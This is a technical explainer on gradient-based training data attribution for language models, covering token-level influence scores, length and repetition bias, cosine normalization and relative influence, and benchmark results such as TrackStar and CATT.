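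TRAK usually multiplies the gradient of the entire model by one random matrix. Yu and colleagues trained about 130 million parameters, so splitting this score by token would mean building a vector with 130 million entries for every token. They compute this dense version only for whole documents. For token scores, they use a variant that projects each layer separately and can compress aₜ and gₜ before multiplying them. TracIn adds up gradient dot products from several saved checkpoints, and they compute its token scores only with the layer-by-layer version, not the exact one.

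Unit normalization divides a text's gradient by the gradient's length, which depends on every token. Suppose a text has two tokens with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the query's gradient is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The text's gradient is their sum, (3, 4), which has length 5, and its cosine similarity with the query's gradient is 1. Dividing each token's dot product with the query's gradient by 5 gives 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. Normalizing each token's gradient separately gives 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4.

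Even the first version's scores are hard to compare between documents. If a document gains a third token whose gradient has length 12 and is perpendicular to the other two and to the query, the length of the summed gradient becomes 13. The first two scores then fall to 0.14 and 0.25, although those tokens have not changed. Yu and colleagues report token scores for TrackStar but did not compute them for cosine similarity.

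LESS can replace an example's raw gradient with the update that Adam, a common training algorithm, would make for that example. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, and that estimate includes the current example. At the first training step, a positive entry therefore becomes 1, whatever its size. If two tokens each contribute 1 to an entry, each alone would produce an update of 1, but together they also produce 1, not 2. Liu and colleagues note that this nonlinearity also prevents their library from applying Adam's rescaling after a random projection.

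### What the software stores

Ordinary backpropagation already computes the vectors aₜ and gₜ, so token scores take little extra calculation. Storage is the larger burden. Liu and colleagues' library, dattri-LLM, can keep a layer's gradient either as the full matrix or as the pairs of vectors. For a layer with Nᵢ inputs and Nₒ outputs, the matrix has Nᵢ × Nₒ numbers and the pairs have T × (Nᵢ + Nₒ), where T is the number of tokens.

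The widest layers in Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues used, connect vectors of 3,584 and 18,944 numbers. The full matrix has 68 million entries, while the pairs for a 512-token sequence, one per token, have 11.5 million. The pairs take less space for sequences of up to about 3,000 tokens, and they keep the tokens separate.

Compression makes the matrix smaller than the pairs. If the software projects each vector down to 64 numbers, the matrix has 4,096 entries, while the pairs for 512 tokens have 65,536. The matrix takes one-sixteenth of the space, but it is a sum over positions, so token scores can't be recovered from it. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 such layers, so at two bytes per number, a million sequences of this length would take about 1.6 terabytes as matrices and 26 terabytes as pairs.

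EleutherAI's Bergson library can compute one gradient per sequence or one per token, though its gradient writer leaves the token option off by default. The library can also score the training text as it reads it and save only the scores. A million 512-token sequences then need about 2 gigabytes per query at four bytes per score, but every new query requires another pass over the training text. According to the *Bergson Documentation*, EK-FAC and TrackStar take as much computation in total as one to two training runs, and MAGIC takes as much as three to five. MAGIC saves either one score per document or a two-dimensional array of token scores, according to EleutherAI's *MAGIC Attribution*.

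RapidIn, an earlier system, searches stored gradients quickly. *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2024) reports compressing each gradient more than 200,000-fold, keeping the results in memory or on disk, and finishing searches within minutes, a 6,326-fold speedup. In the code (huawei-lin, *RapidIn*), users must switch compression on, and the default size is then 65,536 numbers per training example. The demonstration uses 52,000 instruction examples and 5,000 more with a planted "Howdy!" backdoor. At the default size and two bytes per number, the compressed gradients would fill about 7.5 gigabytes, and the stated minimum for free disk space is 8 gigabytes. Storing one vector per example keeps no record of positions, and despite the paper's title, token-wise influence is also off by default.

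### A filter for scores that rest on very few tokens

Grosse and colleagues noticed that when nearly all of a sequence's influence came from a handful of tokens, the sequence often seemed irrelevant to the query. They measured this concentration by dividing the L2 norm of the token scores (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values). They marked a sequence as spurious if the ratio was above 2/3, and by default showed the most influential sequence whose ratio was below that threshold.

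If k tokens have the same score s and the rest have zero, the L2 norm is s√k and the L1 norm is sk, so the ratio is 1/√k. The ratio is 1 for one token, 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three. The filter therefore catches influence that comes from about two tokens or fewer. Document A in the example above, the short note with five equally strong tokens, has a ratio of 0.45 and passes.

The filter can miss a dominant token when many other tokens have weak scores. Suppose one token in a 512-token sequence scores 1 and the other 511 score 0.001 each. The L1 norm is 1.511 and the L2 norm is almost exactly 1, so the L2/L1 ratio is 0.66 and the sequence just passes. A sequence half as long with the same pattern would have a ratio of 0.80 and fail. The filter is thus somewhat stricter with short texts.

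Grosse and colleagues leave open whether the very sparse sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence. This matters for fact tracing because a short answer may depend on only one or two predictions. If a passage's influence came equally from predicting the two pieces of a city's name, its ratio would be 0.71, and the filter would mark it as spurious even if it stated the fact. A method that ranks documents by their few highest token scores would favor the same passage.

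## Long and repetitive documents, and normalizing for them

A document can rank highly simply because it is long. Thousands of tokens that have nothing to do with the query each add a small positive or negative amount, and in a large corpus some of these totals come out high by chance. Repetition has a similar effect, because copies of one line push the model's parameters in the same direction. The usual remedy is to divide each document's gradient by its length, which also changes what the score measures. (The length of a gradient here means its size as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

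### How gradients grow with the text

Suppose each of a text's T token gradients has length c. The squared length of their sum equals the T squared lengths plus the dot products between different tokens' gradients. If the token gradients are independent and point in random directions, the dot products average out to about zero, so the sum has length about c√T. If the token gradients are identical, every dot product equals c², so the sum has length cT. Grosse and colleagues describe the same two extremes for second moments, the averages of squared gradients that enter the curvature estimate. These grow as T for independent tokens and as T² for identical ones.

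Real text falls somewhere between. Grosse and colleagues expect gradient directions that reflect grammatical roles to be largely independent from token to token, and directions that reflect the topic to be correlated across the whole text. Even a slight correlation matters in a long document. If the average cosine between two token gradients is ρ, the length of the sum is

c × √(T × (1 + (T − 1)ρ))

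With ρ = 0.01, a text of 100 tokens has a gradient of length 14c, compared with 10c for independent tokens. A text of 2,048 tokens has a gradient of length 210c, compared with 45c for independent tokens and 2,048c for identical ones.

A page that repeats one line comes closest to the identical case, but rarely matches it. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct next token's raw score is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. After reading a line, a model can usually predict the next copy with more confidence, so p rises and the gradient shrinks. Suppose p is 0.25 in the first copy, 0.8 in the second and 0.98 in each of the next 48. The values of 1 − p add up to 0.75 + 0.2 + 48 × 0.02 = 1.91, which is about 2.5 times the first copy's value, not 50 times. Growth in proportion to T is therefore an upper bound.

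If the training loss is a mean over the text's tokens, all these lengths shrink by a factor of T.

| Loss | Independent token gradients | Identical token gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | c√T | cT |
| Mean over tokens | c/√T | c |

With a summed loss, long texts have the longest gradients. With a mean loss, short texts usually do.

### Long texts in one search, short ones in another

Chang and colleagues saw the effect of summed losses when they searched C4 with 5,415 factual queries. Without unit normalization, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages. Only 1.5 percent of the queries had a supporting passage in the top ten results.

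Chance alone can produce this. Suppose irrelevant passages have random token scores with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The total score of a 2,048-token passage then has a standard deviation of 45σ. Among a million such passages, the highest total would be about 4.8 standard deviations above zero, or roughly 215σ. A 20-token passage that states the fact would need token scores averaging almost 11σ to rank above it. The highest random total also rises with the number of passages, so the problem gets worse as the corpus grows.

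*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite bias when selecting fine-tuning examples for a target task. It used the mean loss over each completion's tokens, so longer completions had gradients with smaller norms. Plain dot products heavily favored short examples, and the models trained on them did markedly worse. The average completion in the candidate data ranged from 31 tokens in FLAN V2 to 213 in Open Assistant 1. If token gradients were independent, the gradient of a 31-token completion would have a norm 2.6 times as large as that of a 213-token completion.

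By the same random-score calculation, the mean of T token scores has a standard deviation of σ/√T, so short texts tend to get the most extreme means. Both groups of researchers adopted cosine similarity as the remedy. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* explains LESS's use of cosine similarity as a way to stop long answers from dominating, but Xia and colleagues introduced it because short answers were dominating.

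### Checking a ranking for length bias

The simplest check is a log-log plot of gradient length against token count. For a summed loss, the slope should lie between 0.5 (independent token gradients) and 1 (identical ones). For a mean loss, it should lie between −0.5 and 0.

A plot of scores against token counts for one query is hard to interpret because some correlation may be correct. If training weights all tokens equally, deleting a long document can have a larger effect than deleting a short one. Random noise summed over a document's tokens is negative as often as it is positive, so if long documents appear disproportionately at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, the likely cause is noise.

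It also helps to run unrelated queries, such as one about a singer's birthplace and one about a chemical formula, and look for documents that rank near the top for both. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured this kind of overlap on image classifiers. For each of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, they recorded the most influential training image. Ordinary influence functions returned only 2,704 different training images, while their normalized version returned 8,776. Drawing 10,000 times at random, with replacement, from the 60,000 training images would give about 9,200 different ones.

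All images in that dataset are the same size, so size didn't cause the overlap. The model predicted the repeated images badly, often because they were mislabeled or unusual, and badly predicted examples have large gradients. Similarly, a short passage of garbled characters may have a larger gradient than a page of ordinary prose, so the same documents can recur across rankings even if scores don't correlate with token count.

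### Unit normalization and relative influence

Unit normalization compares only the directions of the document's and the query's gradients, so a long gradient does not raise a document's score, whether the length comes from many tokens, repetition or surprising text.

For the same reason, summed and averaged losses give identical scores.

Barshan and colleagues derived a similar rule from a constrained problem. Let g be the gradient of a training example, and suppose we change the example's weight in training by ε. To first order, the query's loss changes by −ε times the example's influence score, written I(q, d). The example with the highest influence may also change the model's behavior on everything else, so they looked for the example that changes the query's loss the most within a limit on the overall change:

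maximize |ε × I(q, d)| over d and ε

subject to: the average of (change in loss)² is at most δ²

The average is over outputs sampled from the model itself. Let F be the Fisher information matrix, which stands in for the Hessian here. The loss of a sampled output with gradient v changes by −ε vᵀF⁻¹g. Squaring this and averaging over the samples gives ε² gᵀF⁻¹FF⁻¹g, because F is the average of vvᵀ. That simplifies to ε² gᵀF⁻¹g, and gᵀF⁻¹g is the example's influence on itself, I(d, d). The constraint therefore allows ε to be at most δ/√I(d, d). The change in the query's loss is proportional to ε, so it is largest at that limit. Since δ is the same for every example, the best example is the one with the largest absolute value of

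relative influence = I(q, d) / √I(d, d)

For example, suppose document X has an influence of 10 on the query and 400 on itself, while document Y has an influence of 3 on the query and 4 on itself. Dividing each document's influence on the query by the square root of its influence on itself gives a relative influence of 10/20 = 0.5 for X and 3/2 = 1.5 for Y. For the same overall change to the model, reweighting Y changes the query's loss three times as much as reweighting X.

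Chang and colleagues point out that TrackStar's unit normalization is equivalent to this rule. TrackStar multiplies each compressed gradient by R^(−1/2), where R is its curvature estimate. The squared length of the result is gᵀR⁻¹g, which is the text's influence on itself with R in place of F. The cosine also divides by the length of the query's gradient, but that length is the same for every document, so it doesn't change the ranking.

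Relative influence doesn't estimate the effect of deletion. Deleting a document always lowers its weight to zero, whereas relative influence's constraint allows a larger change in weight for documents with small gradients. To check how much this matters, Barshan and colleagues removed the top training image for each of 100 test images and retrained a simple classifier. The test image's loss rose by an average of 0.0106 when they chose the training image by ordinary influence and 0.0086 when they chose it by relative influence, a difference within the standard errors of 0.002 to 0.003. But removing the images chosen by ordinary influence changed the losses on the training set 13 times as much. In this experiment, normalization found much more specific examples with little reduction in their effect on the test image.

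They also trained a model to guess the language of a surname. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", ordinary influence returned six Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese. Relative influence returned names such as "Gasyukov" and "Tzarakov", all ending in "kov". These names are closer to what most people would accept as an explanation, although someone cleaning the dataset might learn more from the six misclassified names.

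### TrackStar's ablations

Chang and colleagues tested normalization on C4 and on T-REx, a set of 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Corpus | Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Dot product | 0.003 | 0.015 | +0.04% |
| C4 | Cosine | 0.252 | 0.393 | +1.95% |
| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |
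| T-REx | Dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 | +0.35% |
| T-REx | Cosine | 0.266 | 0.358 | +0.65% |
| T-REx | Cosine, curvature correction | 0.290 | 0.399 | +0.85% |
| T-REx | Cosine, optimizer rescaling | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71% |
| T-REx | Cosine, both corrections | 0.295 | 0.406 | +0.87% |
| T-REx | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |

TrackStar differs from the version with both corrections only in that it estimates curvature partly from the queries. In the C4 tests, even the dot product includes the optimizer rescaling.

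Unit normalization accounts for most of the improvement in MRR and recall. It multiplied MRR by about 84 on C4 and by about 4 on T-REx. The larger gain on C4 is consistent with varying length being a large part of the problem, since C4 passages can have up to 2,048 tokens while the T-REx texts are single sentences. But C4 is also a much larger and noisier corpus, and the researchers judged support with an entailment model on C4 and with the dataset's own annotations on T-REx. The 4-fold improvement on T-REx suggests that gradients vary considerably for reasons other than length.

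The tail-patch results are more surprising. The test sets no limit on how much the extra training step changes the rest of the model, so one might expect passages with large gradients to do well. They did worse, and Chang and colleagues conclude that normalization removes noise. The random totals in the calculation above would explain this, because a long passage can score highly without having any real effect on the answer. (If their training step averages the loss over the passage's tokens, as most pretraining code does, the step also shrinks a long passage's advantage. The test would then be somewhat kinder to cosine similarity than removal from a token-weighted training set would be.)

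Small benchmarks can hide the problem. Chang and colleagues reran TRAK, which doesn't use unit normalization, and got an MRR of 0.401 with 300 distractors per query but only 0.001 on all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute this partly to the missing normalization and partly to a factor that TRAK applies to whole examples instead of single tokens. The number of candidates also matters, because the highest of 300 normally distributed random scores is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above average, while the highest of 19.6 million is about 5.3.

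Other researchers have adopted relative influence without testing it against plain influence. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoGra, an efficient way to compress gradients, and searched a billion tokens of web text. Choe and colleagues switched to relative influence because plain influence functions frequently returned outliers with large gradients. With relative influence, the top result for a pitch that Llama 3 wrote for a dream-control device was an article about lucid dreaming. But some top results had no visible connection to the output, especially for Pythia-1.4B, the smallest of their three models. They suggest that the outputs may have been incoherent, that the billion-token sample may have lacked similar text, or that gradients may reflect features people don't notice. In their conference slides, Chang and colleagues match LoGra to the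 row with cosine and curvature correction, and LESS to the row with cosine and optimizer rescaling. The two rows score almost the same on T-REx.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested relative influence by retraining. They used it to rank 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by how much each supported a small model's grasp of a grammatical rule. They set aside sentences that directly contained the construction, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest and trained again. As a control, they removed random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequency. Accuracy fell further without the high-ranked sentences for all 15 grammatical phenomena in all five models, by a median of 12 percentage points. If the lengths had not been matched, removing the high-ranked sentences could have lowered accuracy more just by removing more text. The experiment shows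 that the normalized scores find sentences that matter as a group, but not that they do so better than unnormalized scores.

### Length in the curvature estimate

TrackStar normalizes last, so normalization can't undo the influence of long passages on earlier steps. The curvature estimate is R = λR_eval + (1 − λ)R_train, where R_eval comes from the gradients of the queries and R_train from those of the training texts. Each training text adds the product of its gradient with itself to R_train, so its weight there grows with the square of its gradient's length. A text with a gradient 10 times as long has 100 times the weight in determining which directions are common enough to shrink.

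The queries need enough weight in R to shrink the directions they all share, such as those that reflect the wording of the prompt template. Chang and colleagues aimed to shrink about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions, so they chose λ to make the 1,000th largest singular value (a measure of strength along one direction) roughly equal in λR_eval and (1 − λ)R_train. This required raising λ from 0.90 for the Wikipedia sentences to 0.99 for the longer C4 passages.

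At the balance point, R_train is λ/(1 − λ) times as strong as R_eval, which is 9 times for T-REx and 99 times for C4. Second moments grow in proportion to text length T when token gradients are independent, so this 11-fold increase would fit texts about 11 times as long. C4 passages average about 440 tokens, and 40 tokens is a plausible length for a Wikipedia sentence. The agreement is rough, since Chang and colleagues chose λ from only four values. Even so, λ will probably need to be set again when TrackStar is used on a corpus with longer documents.

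### Repeated lines after normalization

One question Chang and colleagues examined was "Présent is in the following language:". The model answered "English", but the reference answer was French. TrackStar's third-ranked passage for the model's answer was a web page that repeats a notice saying an entry is "only available in English", with small changes to the list of languages. TrackStar normalizes its gradients, so the size of the page's gradient can't explain the ranking.

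Chang and colleagues suspect that the gradients of many loosely relevant statements add up over a passage. This can happen even with cosine similarity if the copies differ slightly. Suppose each notice's gradient has a component of 0.1 along the query's gradient and an independent component of length 1 in other directions. One notice then has a cosine of about 0.10 with the query. For 50 notices, the shared components add up to 5, but the independent ones partly cancel and add up to only √50, or 7.1, so the cosine rises to 5/√(25 + 50) = 0.58.

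If the 50 notices had identical gradients, the cosine would stay at 0.10, because both components would grow 50-fold. Normalization therefore cancels the effect of exact repetition, but a page still scores higher if it repeats the same theme with variations. A page with one relevant notice among 50 unrelated lines scores much lower, because the other lines lengthen the gradient without adding to the match.

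The page about English may be correctly ranked high, because it could have made the model more likely to answer "English" to any question about a language, a possibility Chang and colleagues mention. It is still useless as evidence about the word "Présent". Removing repeated lines before scoring would lower its rank, but the score would then describe a page the model never trained on.

### The four documents, normalized

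Normalization changes the ranking of the four invented documents from the comparison of sums and means. A is a short note, B is a long, slightly relevant text, C is one line repeated 50 times, and D is a long text containing the note's five strong tokens. Assume that every token gradient has length 1 and that the gradients within a document are perpendicular, except that the 50 copies of C's line have identical gradients. A has 50 tokens, so its gradient has length √50 ≈ 7.1. B and D have 2,000 tokens each, so their gradients have length √2,000 ≈ 44.7. One copy of C's 20-token line has a gradient of length √20 ≈ 4.5, so the 50 copies together have a gradient of length 50√20 ≈ 224.

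| Document | Sum of token scores | Gradient length | Sum divided by gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, short note | 20 | 7.1 | 2.83 |
| B, slightly relevant throughout | 40 | 44.7 | 0.89 |
| C, repeated line | 50 | 224 | 0.22 |
| D, long text with A's strong tokens | 20 | 44.7 | 0.45 |

Dividing the last column by the length of the query's gradient gives the cosines. If that length is 10, A's cosine is 0.28.

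C had the highest sum but ranks last after normalizing. A single copy of its line would have the same normalized score, 1/√20 = 0.22, so the repetition no longer raises its score. The same holds if later copies have smaller gradients in the same direction, because the score and the gradient length shrink by the same factor. But if the copies had independent gradients, C's gradient length would be √1,000 = 31.6 and its normalized score 1.58, which would put it second. A repetitive page's normalized score therefore depends on how similar its copies' gradients are.

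With normalization, A's score is 6.3 times D's, compared with 40 times under the mean, because the padding lengthens D's gradient by a factor of √40 instead of 40. D still ranks below B, even though D contains the five tokens that state the fact. For deletion under token-weighted training, the normalized ranking is wrong about C, whose removal would lower the probability of the completion the most.

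### Format and query length

For fine-tuning data, the direction of a gradient may largely reflect the form of the answer. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* put the questions of five benchmarks into seven answer formats each, including True/False, multiple choice and JSON, and compared the answer gradients of the resulting 35 datasets by cosine. Because the gradients of single examples are noisy, the average cosine between two datasets was divided by √(c₁c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the average cosines between examples within each dataset. If c₁ were 0.25 and c₂ were 0.16, a raw cosine of 0.08 would become 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

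The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between datasets with different questions but the same type of answer format, and near zero between datasets with the same questions but different types of format. The pattern held for eight models and from early pretraining through fine-tuning. The researchers also found it in the data that Xia and colleagues had selected with LESS. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the whole pool.

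Format is closely tied to length, since a multiple-choice answer may be one letter and a worked solution hundreds of tokens. Selecting by cosine can therefore still favor short answers for a short-answer task. This doesn't necessarily hurt the benchmark score. The 5 percent of the data that LESS selected for MMLU raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 50.2, compared with 46.5 for a random 5 percent. *Form Over Content* tests only question-answering examples in English, so its experiments don't show that pretraining documents behave the same way.

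Keeping only the sign of each entry also gives all gradients the same length. Xia and colleagues tried this as a simplified model of Adam's update. Data selected this way gave an average benchmark score of 47.8, compared with 50.5 for their usual version and 46.0 for random data. Equal lengths are evidently not enough if the relative sizes of a gradient's entries are lost.

Query length can't bias the ranking for a single query, because it is the same for every document, but it can matter when developers compare scores across queries. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) reports that tasks with shorter answers had higher average influence scores, with a correlation of −0.769 across six of seven tasks. MMLU had the shortest answers and the highest average influence, yet the model's performance on it fell. This evidence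 is limited, because the seventh task, IFEval, didn't fit the pattern and the correlation for individual examples was only −0.083. Still, a developer who picks the documents with the highest scores on any of several tasks should first check whether one task's scores are generally higher than the others'.

### What normalized scores lose

Cosine scores don't add when texts are joined. Suppose we join document A to an unrelated text of 50 tokens whose gradient is perpendicular to both A's gradient and the query's. Separately, their normalized scores are 2.83 and 0, but the joined text scores 20/√100 = 2. Scores therefore depend on where texts are divided, including when software splits a document into chunks. Joining A to a copy of itself with the same gradient leaves its score at 2.83, although the predicted effect of deleting both copies is twice that of deleting one. This is a handicap in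 tests that add up document scores, such as the LDS. It may be one reason TrackStar scored below EK-FAC in the GPT-2 experiment by Quirke and colleagues, though the two methods differ in other ways.

Cosines also don't measure the size of an effect. A company that paid authors in proportion to cosines would pay the same for a caption and a book whose gradients pointed in the same direction. When the model already predicts a text almost perfectly, the text's gradient is close to zero, so dividing by the gradient's length magnifies any small errors in it.

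Very short fragments can rank high because they contain few unrelated tokens to lengthen the gradient. In the search by Chang and colleagues, the second-ranked passage for where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa) was a one-line song comment containing "Addis Ababa" and the name of a different Alemayehu. For the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top result was a short listing for a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. If token gradients are independent, a 440-token article needs a total score 4.7 times as high as a 20-token fragment's to rank equally. A minimum length would remove such fragments, but it would also remove short notes that state the fact, like document A.

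Storing the magnitudes that cosines discard takes little space. The compressed gradients of C4 take up 87 terabytes, and storing the length of each passage's gradient as a four-byte number would add about 1.5 gigabytes. Multiplying a cosine by the stored length gives back the unnormalized score, up to a factor that is the same for all documents. A developer could use cosines to find a few hundred candidates, which keeps out most of the long, irrelevant passages. Ranking those candidates by their unnormalized scores would then estimate which deletions would matter most.

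## When the evidence sits in a few tokens

In the invented example, dividing by gradient length still left document D, which contains the five tokens that state the fact, below document B, which is only slightly relevant throughout. Yu and colleagues tested two token-level changes. The first computes gradients from a different loss that gives full weight to tokens the model has learned well. The second, top-k token aggregation, scores each document by the average of its k highest token scores.

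### Invented facts with known sources

In a real corpus, nobody can list every text from which a model learned a fact. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) by creating documents that state made-up facts and fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on those documents. The model could have learned the facts only from these documents, so a correct ranking puts the documents first. Yu and colleagues could also vary one property of the training set at a time, such as the number of documents per fact.

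One task, Function Bindings, teaches the model that an invented function returns the same value for every input. The function names and values are new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven genres, including tutorials, unit tests and cheat sheets. A typical query is "The output of f2(67) is". No document about that function contains this phrasing or this input, so the model has to apply the fact instead of repeating a sentence.

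A harder version adds one distractor for every document. A distractor is a single line that copies the query's wording and ends in the same answer but names a different function.

The other task, Rule Routings, teaches invented sorting rules. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue and any other suitcase goes to the Cedar queue. Each document lists eight worked cases, states the rule, and names three properties that make no difference. The query asks about a new noun, such as "valise", with a combination of properties that no document shows. This task has no distractors.

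The main experiments used 50 facts with 1 to 50 documents each, and three models per setting that differed only in the order of the training data. Yu and colleagues measured Recall@N. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. The models learned the facts. Without distractors, they answered every function query correctly once each fact had at least five documents. On the routing rules, accuracy rose from 69 percent with three documents per rule to 96 percent with fifty.

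### How the usual document scores fail

Most attribution methods failed on these tasks when Yu and colleagues gave each whole document one score, as is standard. On Function Bindings, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with fifty, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. No other gradient-based method in the main comparison exceeded 0.35. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to zero and EK-FAC's to an average of 0.06. On Rule Routings, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25, which only matches words, averaged at least 0.96 on all three versions.

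Part of TRAK's sharp drop in recall comes from compression. The standard version projects each gradient down to 4,000 numbers. When Yu and colleagues kept 126,976, recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51 over the same range.

For the other methods, Yu and colleagues looked at the token scores inside the documents. Only a few tokens stated the fact, and the scores of the rest outweighed theirs. Yu and colleagues call this dilution. It happens because documents contain many irrelevant tokens and because the tokens that state the fact can have very small scores.

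### Why a learned fact has a small gradient

Where the cross-entropy loss is −log p, the negative log-odds loss is −log[p/(1 − p)], which compares p, the probability of the correct token, with the combined probability of all other tokens. Both losses depend on the parameters only through p, so their gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size. Their derivatives with respect to p are:

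cross-entropy: −1/p

negative log-odds: −1/p − 1/(1 − p) = −1/[p(1 − p)]

Dividing one by the other gives

∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

Under cross-entropy, a token that the model predicts with probability 0.25 keeps 75 percent of its log-odds gradient, and one predicted with probability 0.99 keeps 1 percent. So as the model learns a fact better, the tokens that state it count less in a cross-entropy score.

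Suppose a document has one answer token with p = 0.99 and a log-odds score of 5, and 200 other tokens with p = 0.5 and log-odds scores of 0.01 each. Under log-odds, the answer contributes 5 of the total 7. Under cross-entropy, it contributes 0.05 and the other tokens together contribute 1, so the answer's share falls from 71 percent to 5 percent.

CATT is an extreme case of this, because the models trained on each document between 4 and 200 times. In the version with distractors, tokens in the documents that state the facts had an average probability above 0.99. Distractor tokens averaged only about 0.8, probably because nothing in the text predicts the random number in each line. Cross-entropy therefore gave the average distractor token a factor 20 to 30 times as large as that of the average token in a fact document.

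Switching the loss from cross-entropy to log-odds changed which tokens scored highest. With the plain dot product on Function Bindings, the answer token was among a document's ten highest-scoring positions 0.2 to 1.3 times as often as chance under cross-entropy, and 5 to 11 times as often as chance under log-odds. In one Rule Routings document, the highest scores were on item names under cross-entropy and on the words for the correct queue under log-odds. With log-odds, the document rose from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12.

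The new score no longer estimates the effect of deleting the document in the way derived earlier, because the model was trained on cross-entropy. At the end of training, a token with p = 0.99 contributes almost no gradient. But it may have contributed a large one at the start, and a model retrained without the document would lose that contribution too. The log-odds gradient restores some of the token's weight, although it still uses the final model's parameters.

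Methods that use saved checkpoints should measure the early effect directly, but TracIn with cross-entropy averaged only 0.21 on Function Bindings. Yu and colleagues saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints, so the first came after an eighth of training, and the training loss had fallen quickly. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) similarly notes that TracIn is likely to fail if the model already answers the query perfectly at the first checkpoint, because the query's loss then has no room to change.

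### What each change contributes

Yu and colleagues show the combined effect with the plain dot product on one model, trained with distractors and fifty documents per fact. Recall was 0.01 with cross-entropy averaged over all tokens. Averaging only the ten highest token scores raised it to 0.30, and switching to log-odds while keeping all tokens raised it to 0.35. Making both changes raised it to 1.00.

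The two changes raised average recall across all tested settings for each of the six methods, by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 (the dot product). Each change mattered in different settings, as the averages over different numbers of documents per fact show.

| Task and method | Cross-entropy, mean | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, mean | Log-odds, sum | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
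| Function Bindings, dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Function Bindings, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, TrackStar | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | same as mean | 0.13 |
| Rule Routings, dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
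| Rule Routings, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Without distractors, the loss accounts for nearly all the gain on Function Bindings, and selecting tokens adds almost nothing. With distractors, the log-odds mean still fails, because dividing by length favors the 12-token distractors. Replacing the mean with the sum raises the dot product from 0.05 to 0.85 and EK-FAC from 0.18 to 0.99. Most of the apparent benefit of selecting tokens in this setting therefore comes from no longer dividing by the document's length. Only the remaining gain, from 0.85 to 0.99 for the dot product, requires token selection.

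TrackStar is the exception. Its token scores are still divided by the norm of the document's whole gradient, even when only the top ten tokens are selected. If token gradients were independent, a 240-token document's gradient norm would be about 4.5 (√20) times a distractor's, which would shrink its token scores by the same factor relative to the distractor's. Yu and colleagues suspect this explanation but did not check it.

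With both changes, the plain dot product did almost as well as EK-FAC on Function Bindings. The curvature correction still helped on Rule Routings, where the dot product reached 0.31 and EK-FAC 0.55.

### Removing the top documents from a less artificial corpus

Yu and colleagues also tested the changes on FTRACE-TREX, a fact-tracing benchmark with about 1.56 million training examples, each a Wikipedia sentence with one entity masked out. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, to fill in the masks. They then chose 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning, removed the documents that each method ranked highest for those facts, and retrained with eight random seeds. Models retrained without any removal answered 86 percent of the 50 facts correctly on average. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell below that control after the removal of 11,522 examples,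 under 1 percent of the corpus.

| Method | Original score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | not available |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |

For comparison, removing BM25's top documents lowered accuracy by 15 points.

Changing the loss helped every method. TRAK already takes gradients of the log-odds, so for TRAK the change was to omit a correction factor. The gains were smaller when fewer examples were removed. With 2,000 removed, TRAK's drop rose only from 9 to 13 points.

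Selecting the top ten tokens made little difference here. With log-odds, it changed the drop by at most six points in either direction across the three removal sizes. Yu and colleagues suggest that how much selection helps depends on how widely the scores spread within a document. The form of the data probably matters too. In FTRACE-TREX the model predicts only the masked entity, so the rest of the sentence adds no terms to the loss. In ordinary language-model training the model predicts every token, and most of those predictions have nothing to do with the query.

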